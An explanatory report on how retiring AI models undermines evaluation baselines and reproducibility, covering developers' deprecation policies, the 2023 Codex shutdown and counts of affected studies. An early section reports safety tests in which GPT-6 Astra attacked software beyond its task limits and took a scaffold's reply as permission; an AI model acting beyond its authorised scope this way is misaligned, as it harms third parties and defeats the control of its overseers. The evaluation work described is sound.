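# Keeping earlier AI models and evaluation baselines available after models are retired or replaced

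## What an evaluation baseline consists of, and how models are retired

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models and sell access to them. A customer's program sends text to the company's servers through an interface called an API and receives text back. The company keeps the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that, together with the software that runs them, make up the model. A year or two after release, sometimes sooner, the company stops serving the model and recommends a newer one. Most customers can switch, but switching doesn't help a researcher who has published a finding about the old model, because nobody outside the company can now run that model to check whether the finding holds.

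Losing access to an old model affects more than old papers, because much of what evaluators report about a new model is a comparison with an older one. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated security exercises in which the model sometimes attacked software outside the limits of its task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Without the older models' results, the 29.2% figure would be hard to interpret, because any capable model might do this in a simulation of this kind.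 The comparison with Sol shows that the behaviour became between four and five times as common from one model to the next, at least on this test.

### The parts of a baseline

An evaluation baseline is an earlier result against which a new one is compared, together with everything an evaluator needs to reproduce the earlier result. For Sol's 6.3%, that means the model snapshot, the task suite, the scaffold, the grader, the sampling settings and the stored outputs.

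A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. Developers also offer aliases, which are names they can point to different snapshots over time. The name gpt-5-mini is an alias for that dated model, as a user explained in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to Google's Gemini API changelog, the alias gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so a study that ran through that spring and recorded only the alias may have mixed two models. To run a test again, researchers need access to the same snapshot and its exact name so they know which model to request.

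The task suite is the fixed set of test problems, including their exact wording. Without it, a later score may differ only because the problems changed. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, avoided this by comparing Astra with Sol "on the same benchmark snapshot" (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Wording alone affected the results of AISI's exercises. The attacks became substantially rarer when AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

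A different suite can reverse the comparison. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI described its own test of whether a model oversteps the intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Both sets of figures may well be right, but anyone who wants to work out why they rank the models in opposite order will need both suites and both models.

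The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and repeated turns during a test. In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the scaffold automatically told it to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes took as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so an evaluator who rebuilt the test with a different automatic reply could get a different figure for Astra but the same one for Sol. AISI also used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment. If a hosted model runs the simulation, it has its own retirement date, and the evaluator can lose the test conditions while Sol is still available.

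A baseline also includes the grader, the program or model that scores the outputs. In a separate set of tests for sabotage of safety research, AISI ran models through 297 scenarios and had language models grade the transcripts alongside human reviewers. If the grader changes, every score may shift, even for models that have not changed.

Sampling settings control how much chance affects a model's output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one. The "temperature" sets how varied the draws are, and a fixed seed makes them repeatable. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that hosted models are non-deterministic and offer few such settings. Anthropic and Google have since begun to withdraw the temperature setting. A baseline also includes limits on computing, because AISI found in 2026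 that raising the cap on what an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. Without these values, an evaluator cannot tell whether a difference between two runs is real or comes from the settings.

The last part is the stored outputs: the transcripts and scores of the original runs. They decide which of two checks remains possible.

- A rerun means running the same model again on the same or a corrected test. It requires access to the model.
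- A reanalysis means computing the results again from stored outputs or scores. It does not require the model.

Once a model is gone, evaluators can still reanalyse its saved transcripts, but they can't run new tests on it. If AISI came to doubt its count of completed attacks, it could recount them from Sol's transcripts. Those transcripts can't show what Sol would have done under a prompt it never received. The main limitation AISI named is that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation, and an evaluator who builds a more convincing simulation will have to run Sol in it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* noted that GPT-5.5's zero came from a smaller set of tests. More runs could make that result more certain, but only while GPT-5.5 is still available.

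AISI made such a comparison on 1 December 2026. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it ran both Astra models and Sol on Zero Energy, a new simulated company network. The Astra models reached the goal in every completed run and Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Because the network was new, AISI could not have used stored output from Sol for the comparison. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Sol would probably still fail if the router were fixed, since it failed even with the advantage. But the Astra models might no longer succeed every time, and finding out would require rerunning them. The median successful run of GPT-6 Astra lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429.

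### Four degrees of keeping a model

A developer may keep a model after it stops selling access to it. How the developer keeps the model affects what outsiders can still check.

| How the developer keeps the model | Who can run it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored privately | The developer | Published outputs and scores, by reanalysis |
| On-request access | The developer and the applicants it accepts | Accepted applicants can rerun tests; others rely on their reports |
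| Public service | Any customer | Anyone can rerun tests, within the settings and safeguards of the service |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone can rerun tests, choose the settings and examine the weights |

A developer that stores a retired model's weights privately can still make the model available later. Until then, outsiders cannot use the model or confirm that the stored weights are the ones that produced a published result.

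The options further down the table give more people access, but not always better access. AISI ran its September test with Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block cyberattacks, switched off. Ordinary customers cannot switch them off, so public service would not be enough to repeat that test. On-request access would be enough if its terms allowed the classifiers to be switched off. Public service has another weakness, which La Malfa and colleagues mention in passing. The model behind a company's API may differ from the one behind its web page, and customers cannot see either model.

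Open weights remove most of these obstacles. Anyone who has downloaded the files can run them for as long as the hardware lasts, and the developer cannot recall them. Small models can run on modest hardware; La Malfa and colleagues put a model of seven billion weights on a single graphics processor with 28 GB of memory. The largest models need a data centre. Open weights preserve only the model, so somebody still has to keep the suite, the scaffold and the grader.

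### How Anthropic retires a model

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the rules and dates for retiring Claude models and defines four states. An active model has full support. A legacy model receives no more updates and may be deprecated next. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and set a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail. The legacy state seems to be little used in practice, since no model in Anthropic's table had it in early December 2026. One deprecated model, Claude Mythos Preview, had lacked a retirement date since June.

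Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It posts the notice online and emails customers who are actively using the model, so a researcher who finished a study the year before would not get the email.

| Model | Released | Notice given | Retired | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 March 2024 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
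| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | just under 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

The release dates are those of the public launches. The dates in the model names mark the snapshots and can be a few days earlier (29 February 2024 for Opus 3). Notice periods shrank along with the models' lifetimes, from 189 days between notice and retirement for Opus 3 to 61 or 62 days for the other three. Two months is a short time to learn of a retirement, find the money for more runs and finish them, and peer review of a paper can easily take longer.

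For each model still in service, Anthropic publishes a date before which it will not retire the model. Models can stay in service longer. Claude Haiku 4.5's date was 15 October 2026, and it was still active in December. A model that Anthropic has retired may still be available through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed service on Google Cloud, which resell Claude models and set their own retirement schedules. Anthropic says it retires old models to make capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that researchers lose material for comparative studies, and has committed to preserving the weights.

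### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI uses three states for its models: active, deprecated and shutdown. It gives at least six months' notice for ordinary models, which is longer than Anthropic's minimum. Specialised variants get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it. Its models have also tended to last longer than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set the shutdown of a June 2023 GPT-4 snapshot for 23 October 2026, more than three years later.

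OpenAI has not always followed the six-month rule. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, half the stated minimum for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason for the difference in its list. After a shutdown, some developers may be able to keep using the model by buying dedicated capacity on request through the sales department.

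OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT, its consumer product, on a separate schedule from the API. In May 2026 it gave 90 days' notice for removing o3 from ChatGPT and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, and made no change to the API. A study whose participants use the ChatGPT app can therefore lose access to its model while programmers can still use that model through the API.

Google's rules are less clear. *Gemini deprecations*, its schedule for the Gemini API, lists only the earliest possible dates, as TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, noted in a calendar of coming retirements. The actual notice varies. According to Google's changelog, the Gemini 2.0 models had about three and a half months, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 11 days. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a finished product on 13 August 2026 and had replaced it by 8 October, eight weeks later, with no earlier warning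 in the changelog.

Google can also close a model to new users before retiring it. From 18 September 2026 it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, and said that it would serve them "until further notice". It gave further notice on 2 November. A thread on its developer forum, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, takes its title from the refusal message. The restriction is a problem for research because it can shut out independent teams that have not used the models before and want to check somebody else's result.

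### Failed requests and rerouted requests

Requests to Anthropic's API for a retired Claude model return a 404 (not found) error. In May 2026, Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to larger customers, listed the same error as the typical response for a retired model. On the Gemini API, however, Google has since 8 October sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The notice of 2 November extended this to Gemini 2.5 Pro. From 1 December, all requests for that model were to go to Gemini 3.8 Flash at the newer model's prices, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's entry.

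Rerouting requests to a newer model is arguably better for a business, since its software keeps working, but an error is much safer for a researcher. Suppose a team reruns a 2025 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original script. If the request fails, the script stops, and the team reports that the model is no longer available. If Google reroutes the request, the script finishes and records the newer model's answers under the old model's name. If the scores then match the published ones, the team will wrongly conclude that it has replicated the finding on the original model. If they differ, a sound finding will appear to have failed to replicate. A chart of the model's monthly scores would show a sudden change in December, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the scores came from two models.

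Rerouting distorts more results when the old model was the grader, because every system it scored then appears to get better or worse on the same day.

A careful team can notice a switch between models from the change in its bill. If the provider returns the name of the model that answered, a log of those names may also show the switch. A team that stored outputs from before the change can send the same prompts again and compare, although with only a few prompts, random variation in sampling could hide the difference.

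## Codex in 2023: three days' notice for a model used in about 100 papers

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice before retiring Codex, compared with the two to six months that are common today. Codex was a family of language models that OpenAI had derived from GPT-3 and trained mainly on public code from GitHub. OpenAI had offered it since August 2021 as a general-purpose programming model, free during a beta phase. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, also ran on it.

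The largest version, code-davinci-002, became popular with researchers partly because it handled ordinary language well and was good at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. It also accepted prompts of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly twice the limit of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which left room for more examples. When the notice came, a Twitter user, jkronand (2023), was writing a tutorial on prompting methods for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The user wrote that all the papers in that field over the past year or so had used code-davinci-002. That is probably an exaggeration, but it explains why people who never used the model for coding were upset to lose it.

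### The notice, the protests and the reversal

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI told customers that it would end support for Codex on 23 March. A customer pasted the email into *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The email covered code-davinci-002 and three other Codex models, and recommended GPT-3.5-Turbo as the replacement. OpenAI's deprecation list now gives the replacement as gpt-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, so the company must have edited the entry later. The list can therefore differ from what OpenAI originally told customers.

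Developers on the forum complained that their prompts were too long for GPT-3.5-Turbo, or that prompts tuned for Codex did not work on ChatGPT. Researchers worried about unfinished work, and jkronand expected that many academics had half-finished papers that "just got an early deadline". Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the decision a strategic misstep because it shook confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on. One unsympathetic reply to jkronand asked who could have foreseen that a closed service would shut down, and told academics to use open-source software.

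OpenAI changed course within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we didn't realize how much people liked this model" and promised to keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Logan Kilpatrick, who spoke for the company, directed researchers to its Researcher Access Program, where they could apply to go on using Codex. (OpenAI would also bring back GPT-4o after protests in 2025.)

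Access continued for a little over nine months. On 6 July 2023 OpenAI announced a second shutdown, this time with six months' notice, and it confirms the date as 4 January 2024. Code-davinci-002 therefore has two entries in the deprecation list, and a reader who finds only the older one will think access ended in March 2023.

Microsoft also offered the Codex model code-davinci-002 through Azure, its cloud service. Customers who had set it up there before 6 July 2023 could keep using it until 5 July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. The Decoder's statement that the March shutdown would eliminate "any possibility of using Codex at all" was therefore too strong. But Azure access was temporary, and researchers who had not set up the model before the July 2023 cutoff could not use it there to check Codex papers.

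Kilpatrick defended OpenAI by telling critics, as The Decoder reported, that the company had always offered Codex as a free beta with tight usage limits, and that it was not one of the company's widely available models. OpenAI also said in the email that closing Codex would let it invest more in its latest models. This is a fair answer to a business that had built a product on a free beta, but a weaker one to researchers, because OpenAI had let them publish findings about the model for a year and a half and those findings would remain in the literature after the beta ended.

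### Kapoor and Narayanan's argument

In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that independent researchers must be able to verify published results. Small changes to a model can have large effects on what people build with it, so verification requires the exact model the original team used. If researchers repeat the work on a newer model and get a different result, they cannot tell whether the change of model caused the difference or the original paper was wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that language models have become research infrastructure, and that OpenAI was not maintaining it responsibly.

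Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, when they tried to reproduce a Codex study of a method for improving summaries of computer code by adding information to the prompt. Most of the original experiments, including all those that measured what each added piece of information contributed, used code-davinci-002 and can no longer be repeated. A smaller part of the study used an unspecified snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo, so Angermeir and colleagues ran that part 30 times on a snapshot that was still available. None of the published scores fell within the range they obtained. The method still slightly beat the ordinary prompt for Java, but did worse for Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that their snapshot was newer and needed different prompts. They may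 well be right, but without the original model they can't rule out that the method never worked as well as reported.

The figure of about 100 papers comes from a keyword search by Kapoor and Narayanan. They found 96 computer science papers dated after August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. They called this a likely undercount because it left out papers that had appeared elsewhere and papers still in draft. The search would also miss any paper that used code-davinci-002 without naming Codex in its abstract, which is quite likely for work on maths or reasoning. However, some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex without running it.

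Higher figures circulated from the start. The same post says that "hundreds of academic papers" would no longer be reproducible, but gives no separate count to support this. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) returns to the lower figure of "nearly a hundred". The search supports about 100 as a rough estimate, while "hundreds" is a plausible guess that could be better tested with later counts of affected studies.

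The first GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-0314, stayed in service until 26 March 2026, three years after its release. OpenAI had said that it would maintain snapshots of its newer models for only three months, and Kapoor and Narayanan were too pessimistic in one respect when they judged the prospects for reproducible research on those models to be "dim-to-nonexistent". But from January 2024 OpenAI let only existing users run gpt-4-0314, much as Google later did with Gemini 2.5.

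### A study caught halfway

Experiments with human participants are particularly vulnerable to a sudden model retirement because they take months to run. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues were in the middle of one when OpenAI announced the shutdown. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) examined whether people who had taken a single programming course could get working code from a language model by describing what they wanted.

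The team planned to have 120 students from three American institutions each work on eight problems from a set of 48. A web page showed the name of a function and a few examples of its inputs and outputs, and the student described in plain English what the function should do. The page sent the description to code-davinci-002, ran the code it returned, and showed whether the outputs were right. If they weren't, the student could edit the description and try again. The team had piloted the design on 19 students in late 2022, when code-davinci-002 was the most capable coding model available, and recruited for the main study from March to July 2023.

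The team wrote that the shutdown would have "seriously compromised" the results. A student's success depended on the model as well as on the description, so switching models partway through would have made earlier and later students hard to compare. Students who took part in the last month of the study did significantly better than the others. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these students may have been more familiar with tools such as ChatGPT, or had finished their course more recently. If the model had also changed that spring, the change would have been a third possible explanation, with no good way to separate it from the other two.

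Starting again with another model would have been expensive, and perhaps impossible. The team paid each participant $50, but finding new students would have been harder than finding the money. Most participants had taken their programming course before AI coding tools became common, and Nguyen and colleagues expected such people to become increasingly scarce.

OpenAI's reversal let the team finish collecting data with the same model, code-davinci-002. The students eventually solved 57% of their problems, though only 24% of individual attempts succeeded. The paper appeared at a conference in May 2024, four months after OpenAI had shut the model down, so by the time most readers saw the results, they could no longer test a student's description on it.

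Researchers can still check much of the analysis because the team based most of its analyses on outputs from StarCoder, an open-weight coding model that was nearly as capable as Codex. Anyone with the hardware can run StarCoder again on the team's published data. The team chose StarCoder to save money. Because of random sampling, a student might succeed or fail by luck, so the team needed 200 outputs for each of more than 2,000 descriptions to measure how good each description was. Generating them with Codex would have been very expensive.

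Nguyen and colleagues afterwards advised other researchers not to use proprietary models in such studies. They acknowledged that open models might perform worse and would need substantial computing power.

### How good were the alternatives?

OpenAI had told Codex users to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo. Kapoor and Narayanan had suggested open models such as BLOOM, though they said other factors also mattered in deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A South Korean team, Kang, Yoon and colleagues, tested both suggestions on the same task in *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023). They had earlier used code-davinci-002 in a program that reads a software bug report and writes a test that triggers the bug. The shutdown had made that work difficult to reproduce, so they ran the program with 15 models, 11 of them open. Each model made ten attempts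 per bug, and the program ranked the resulting tests.

| Model | Weights | Bugs with a correct test among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Closed | 123 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, March 2023 snapshot | Closed | 115 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, June 2023 snapshot, original prompt | Closed | 23 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, June 2023 snapshot, adapted prompt | Closed | 134 |
| StarCoder | Open | 89 |
| BLOOM | Open | 56 |

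The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo give OpenAI's recommendation some support. On this measure, the March snapshot came close to Codex, and the June snapshot beat it after Kang and colleagues changed the prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo also scored about the same as Codex on HumanEval, a common test of short Python problems, where Nguyen and colleagues report 48% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 46% for code-davinci-002. But before the prompt change, the June snapshot did far worse because it wrote whole test files where the program expected a single test. A business can make that change and carry on, but somebody who altered the experiment to get a score comparable to an old paper's would no longer be testing the original finding.

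BLOOM, the open alternative that Kapoor and Narayanan had named, reproduced fewer than half as many bugs as Codex, so switching to it in March 2023 meant much worse performance. StarCoder, released two months later, reproduced nearly three-quarters as many as Codex. On a separate set of 31 recent bugs, with 50 attempts each, StarCoder reproduced nine and Codex reproduced ten. That sample is too small to show that the gap had nearly closed, but Nguyen and colleagues also report that the best open models matched code-davinci-002 on HumanEval by the time they wrote their paper.

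A team studying how students phrase their requests can probably accept a model that fails somewhat more often. Weaker performance matters more when the ability being studied appears only in larger models. In CodeGen2, an open model family that Kang and colleagues tested, the ability to reproduce bugs appeared suddenly at seven billion weights, so a group that could run only the smaller versions would have found almost nothing to study.

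Running open models also takes computing power. The comparison of 15 models took more than eight months of processing time on graphics processors, plus seven months on ordinary processors. A study of one model needs far less, but a group using Codex had needed no graphics processors. Open weights can't help researchers reproduce findings already published about a closed model.

### What the reversal granted

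Altman's promise gave temporary access to researchers who filled in a form and were approved by OpenAI. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that nobody knew who counted as a researcher, how long applicants would wait or how many OpenAI would accept. Their main complaint was that OpenAI offered Codex only "for a limited period of time", without giving an end date. A team such as Nguyen's, which needed a few more months to complete an experiment, could manage on those terms.

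Reproducibility requires access to a fixed snapshot for as long as people rely on the findings, which may be many years. People unconnected with the original work, including those who doubt it, also need access. A company that approves each applicant can decide who checks claims about its own product. There is no evidence that OpenAI turned critics away, but outsiders had no way to know.

The Researcher Access Program still exists, but it now makes current models cheaper and offers no access to retired ones. Successful applicants receive up to $1,000 in credits to spend within 12 months on any publicly available model, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*. The programme is also too slow to help many teams finish their work before a shutdown. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to issue credits, according to its *Researcher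 Access Program FAQ*. A team that has just missed a review could wait about four months for its credits, but OpenAI's rules allow it to retire a preview model, probably its closest current equivalent to the Codex beta, with two weeks' notice.

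## How many published studies depend on retired models

Kapoor and Narayanan's search for Codex papers covered one family of models. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) made a much larger count in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, covering biomedical papers that used any of the 50 most common language models. They compared each paper's publication date with the model's actual or planned retirement date. In about 42% of cases, the model had already been retired or was due to be retired within two years of publication.

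### Counting models in biomedical papers

The team searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for papers since January 2022 with terms such as "large language model" or "artificial intelligence" in the title or abstract. They left out reviews, editorials and letters. They had GPT-4o go through 61,077 abstracts and list every existing model that the researchers had applied to a biomedical task. Two people checked 50 of the results and found them 96.2% accurate on average. Most errors were models GPT-4o had missed, and few were models it had made up.

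Next, the team merged different spellings of the same name and dropped names too vague to date, such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude". They took release and retirement dates from the developers' lists. This left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. Each mention is one model in one paper, so a paper that compares GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 counts as two mentions.

Closed commercial models made up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, whose makers don't publish a version schedule. OpenAI's models accounted for 65.7%, so one company's retirement decisions affect most of this literature. Mentions grew from 399 in 2023 to 4,570 in 2025.

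Of the 8,931 mentions, 3,715 (41.6%) involved a model whose retirement date was before publication or less than 730 days after it. In 256 cases the developer had retired the model before the paper came out. Across all models with a known retirement date, the average time from publication to retirement was about 18 months.

| Model | Papers | Retirement date in the count | Average time from publication to retirement | Papers published after retirement |
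|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 23 October 2026 | 660 days | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1,302 | None | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,256 | 23 October 2026 | 708 days | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 172 | 28 October 2025 | 98 days | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 24 September 2025 | 58 days | 43 |
| GPT-3 | 63 | 4 January 2024 | 37 days after retirement | 32 |

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it 16 months later, in October 2025. A third of the papers that used it appeared after its retirement, so their readers could never rerun the work on Anthropic's service. Wolfrath and colleagues point out that peer review and publication alone can take up much of the time a commercial model is available.

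### How far to trust the 42%

The figure is a share of mentions, and the share of papers could be quite different. The papers counted name 1.7 models on average, so if every mention of a short-lived model came from a different paper, 71% of the papers would be affected. The real share is lower, because many papers must name two or more such models, but Wolfrath and colleagues don't report it. A mention also doesn't show how much a paper depends on the model. A study that compares six models is damaged less by losing one of them than a study that uses only one model.

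The team also worked only from abstracts. An abstract may name GPT-4 where the methods section names the exact snapshot, and many abstracts are even vaguer. GPT-4o found a suitable model in 8,506 papers, but the team removed 3,264 of them when it cleaned up the model names. Some used older kinds of language model that the team didn't want to count. Others named only a family such as "ChatGPT", and those are probably harder to reproduce than any of the papers the team kept.

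Using one retirement date per model name understates the risk. The count uses October 2026 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but OpenAI shut down the June 2023 snapshot of that model on 13 September 2024. A paper that used this snapshot and was published in January 2024 would be classed as safe, with 33 months until its model's retirement, even though the exact model was gone after eight months.

GPT-4o has a similar problem, and it matters more because so many papers used the model. When the team looked up the dates in July 2026, OpenAI had scheduled a shutdown for the first GPT-4o snapshot but not for the two later ones. The team recorded GPT-4o as having no retirement date. In October OpenAI announced that both later snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. If all 1,302 GPT-4o papers now counted as short-lived, the share would be:

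(3,715 + 1,302) / 8,931 = 56%

This is an upper bound for the corrected share, because some of those papers are too old to qualify. The 730 days before 14 January 2027 begin on 14 January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so a paper published that autumn came out more than two years before the later snapshots shut down. Wolfrath and colleagues don't say how many GPT-4o papers came out before 2025. Across all models, 72% of mentions date from 2025 or later, and if GPT-4o followed the same pattern, the corrected share would be 52%. The actual share is probably between 52% and the upper bound, since GPT-4o is newer than most models in the count. Including the 124 papers that used GPT-4o mini, which will shut down on the same day, would raise the upper bound to just under 58%.

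The two-year cutoff measures how soon a model is retired, and it matters less as time passes. In July 2026, only 898 mentions, a tenth of the total, involved a model that its developer had already retired. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and o1 to shut down in October, and by November it no longer listed them among its coming shutdowns. Adding the papers that used these four models brings the share to about 54%. GPT-5 is due to follow on 11 December and GPT-4o in January. If OpenAI keeps to those dates, roughly 72% of all mentions, and more than nine in ten mentions of closed commercial models, will involve a retired model. A few customers may still be able to use one through a cloud reseller or dedicated capacity.

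Wolfrath and colleagues give two end dates for their search, March and July 2026, and two figures for the number of abstracts, 61,077 and 65,955. March and the lower figure are probably right, because the yearly totals stop at the first quarter of 2026 and the percentages fit 61,077. These discrepancies hardly affect the 42%. Repeating the count will also be difficult because the team used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which OpenAI will retire in January, though they ran it through Microsoft's Azure, which sets its own retirement dates.

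A result about GPT-4 can be sound even though nobody can run GPT-4 any more. The model's exact accuracy arguably no longer matters for a paper that only asks whether one product is good enough to use, since no hospital can buy it. But papers also draw conclusions about language models in general, or about a way of prompting them, and people continue to cite those conclusions after the product is gone.

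### What stopped a team from rerunning software studies

Researchers have to try to reproduce studies to find out how often a model's retirement is what prevents a check, because a count of retirement dates can't show this. Angermeir and colleagues, whose failed attempt on a Codex study was discussed earlier, did this for papers from two leading software engineering conferences, ICSE 2024 and ASE 2024.

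The researchers started with 85 papers that ran experiments on language models. They kept the 69 that used OpenAI's models so that they could use one setup for all of them. Only 18 of the 69 seemed at first to come with complete code and data, and after closer inspection the researchers could run five. They repeated each one up to 30 times, stopping earlier if the cost reached $500, and calculated the range that should contain 95% of results. They counted a published number as reproducible if it fell inside that range.

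| What the model had to do | Snapshot in the new runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translate code into other programming languages | gpt-4-0613 | Not reproduced. About 46–55% of translations from Python worked; the published figure was 79.9% |
| Summarise code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Not reproduced |
| Write search patterns (regular expressions) from a description | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Not reproduced. 5 of 26 published values fell in the range |
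| Find security flaws in C and C++ code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Partly reproduced. About two-thirds of values fell in the range |
| Sort the entries in computer logs | The one set in the study's own code | Partly reproduced. 25 of 32 values fell in the range |

The team reproduced none of the five in full, but their criterion is easier to meet when results vary a lot. In the security study, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs, so a published value of 75% passed, but this is weak evidence of reproduction. In the log study, the results varied little, and a published value of 0.881 failed because the lowest new result was 0.897. Both studies count as partial successes, although the log study is arguably much more reproducible.

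Retired models explain only a small part of the losses. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had files too incomplete to use. Angermeir and colleagues name retired models as an obstacle in "at least four" of the 18 more promising papers, while their table of problems lists five. Two of those five, one on summaries and one on search patterns, could still be partly run because the original teams had also tested a model that was available. A retired model may have stopped the work in the other three, but each also had another fault, such as broken code or an outside service that had closed, so it isn't clear that keeping the models would have rescued any of them. The table lists no retired model for the other ten papers that failed.

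I would be wrong, however, to conclude that retirement hardly matters.

The missing code hides part of the problem, because nobody got far enough with the other 51 OpenAI papers to find out whether their models still worked. The attempts also took place about a year after publication, when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were still in service. OpenAI has since retired both snapshots named in the table. Angermeir and colleagues published the software for their reruns, but for four of the five studies, the model it calls is no longer available.

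The studies on translating and summarising code suggest that an old result doesn't reliably set a minimum for what current models can do, even though newer models are generally better. On translation, the GPT-4 snapshot in the new runs scored far below the published figure. The original team didn't record which snapshot it used, so the cause could be the model or something else in the setup.

### Ten of fifteen models gone in ten weeks

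The software studies show what happens when the code is missing. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) describes having kept the code and most of the raw outputs, but the models became unavailable. He was testing whether language models give the same answer twice when asked to pick out the rules and conditions in a prompt. He ranked eight models by consistency, using measurements taken between 30 May and 11 June 2026.

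On 17 August, Sarkar tried to reach every model named in the study. Ten of the fifteen were no longer available from the hosting company, including four of the eight in the ranking. The company had withdrawn some on 16 June and the rest on 15 July. All eight ranked models were open, so someone with suitable hardware could probably still run the missing four from published weights. The experiment would not be quite the same, because Sarkar could not confirm which weights the company had been running.

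He had saved 293 raw outputs, so he could check his conclusions without calling a model again. When he repeatedly resampled the prompts and re-ranked the models, the least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the draws. The top two kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The ranking therefore identified the worst model but not the best. Combining repeated measurements by a different, equally reasonable rule also changed the figures for four of the eight models.

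Sarkar could also use the saved outputs to check whether consistent answers were correct, a question he hadn't asked at first. Many of the prompts contained rules with explicit labels, so an ordinary program could extract the right answer and compare it with each output. The models found 86% of the labelled rules on average. About one in five of the rules they presented as copied from the prompt had no matching label in it. Sarkar writes that if he had kept only summary tables, "half this paper would be unfalsifiable".

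Stored outputs could not settle one of his earlier claims, that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible in some structural way. He later noticed that his software timed out after 60 seconds and logged slow answers as failed connections. Models that reason at length before answering can easily take longer than that. Rerunning the same models with a longer limit would have tested this explanation, but the host had retired them, so he withdrew the claim without determining the cause.

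### GPT-4 in 2023: different answers or lost ability?

Wolfrath and colleagues assume a model is unchanged until it is retired, which they acknowledge is generous because providers can change it earlier. The best-known early evidence of such changes comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

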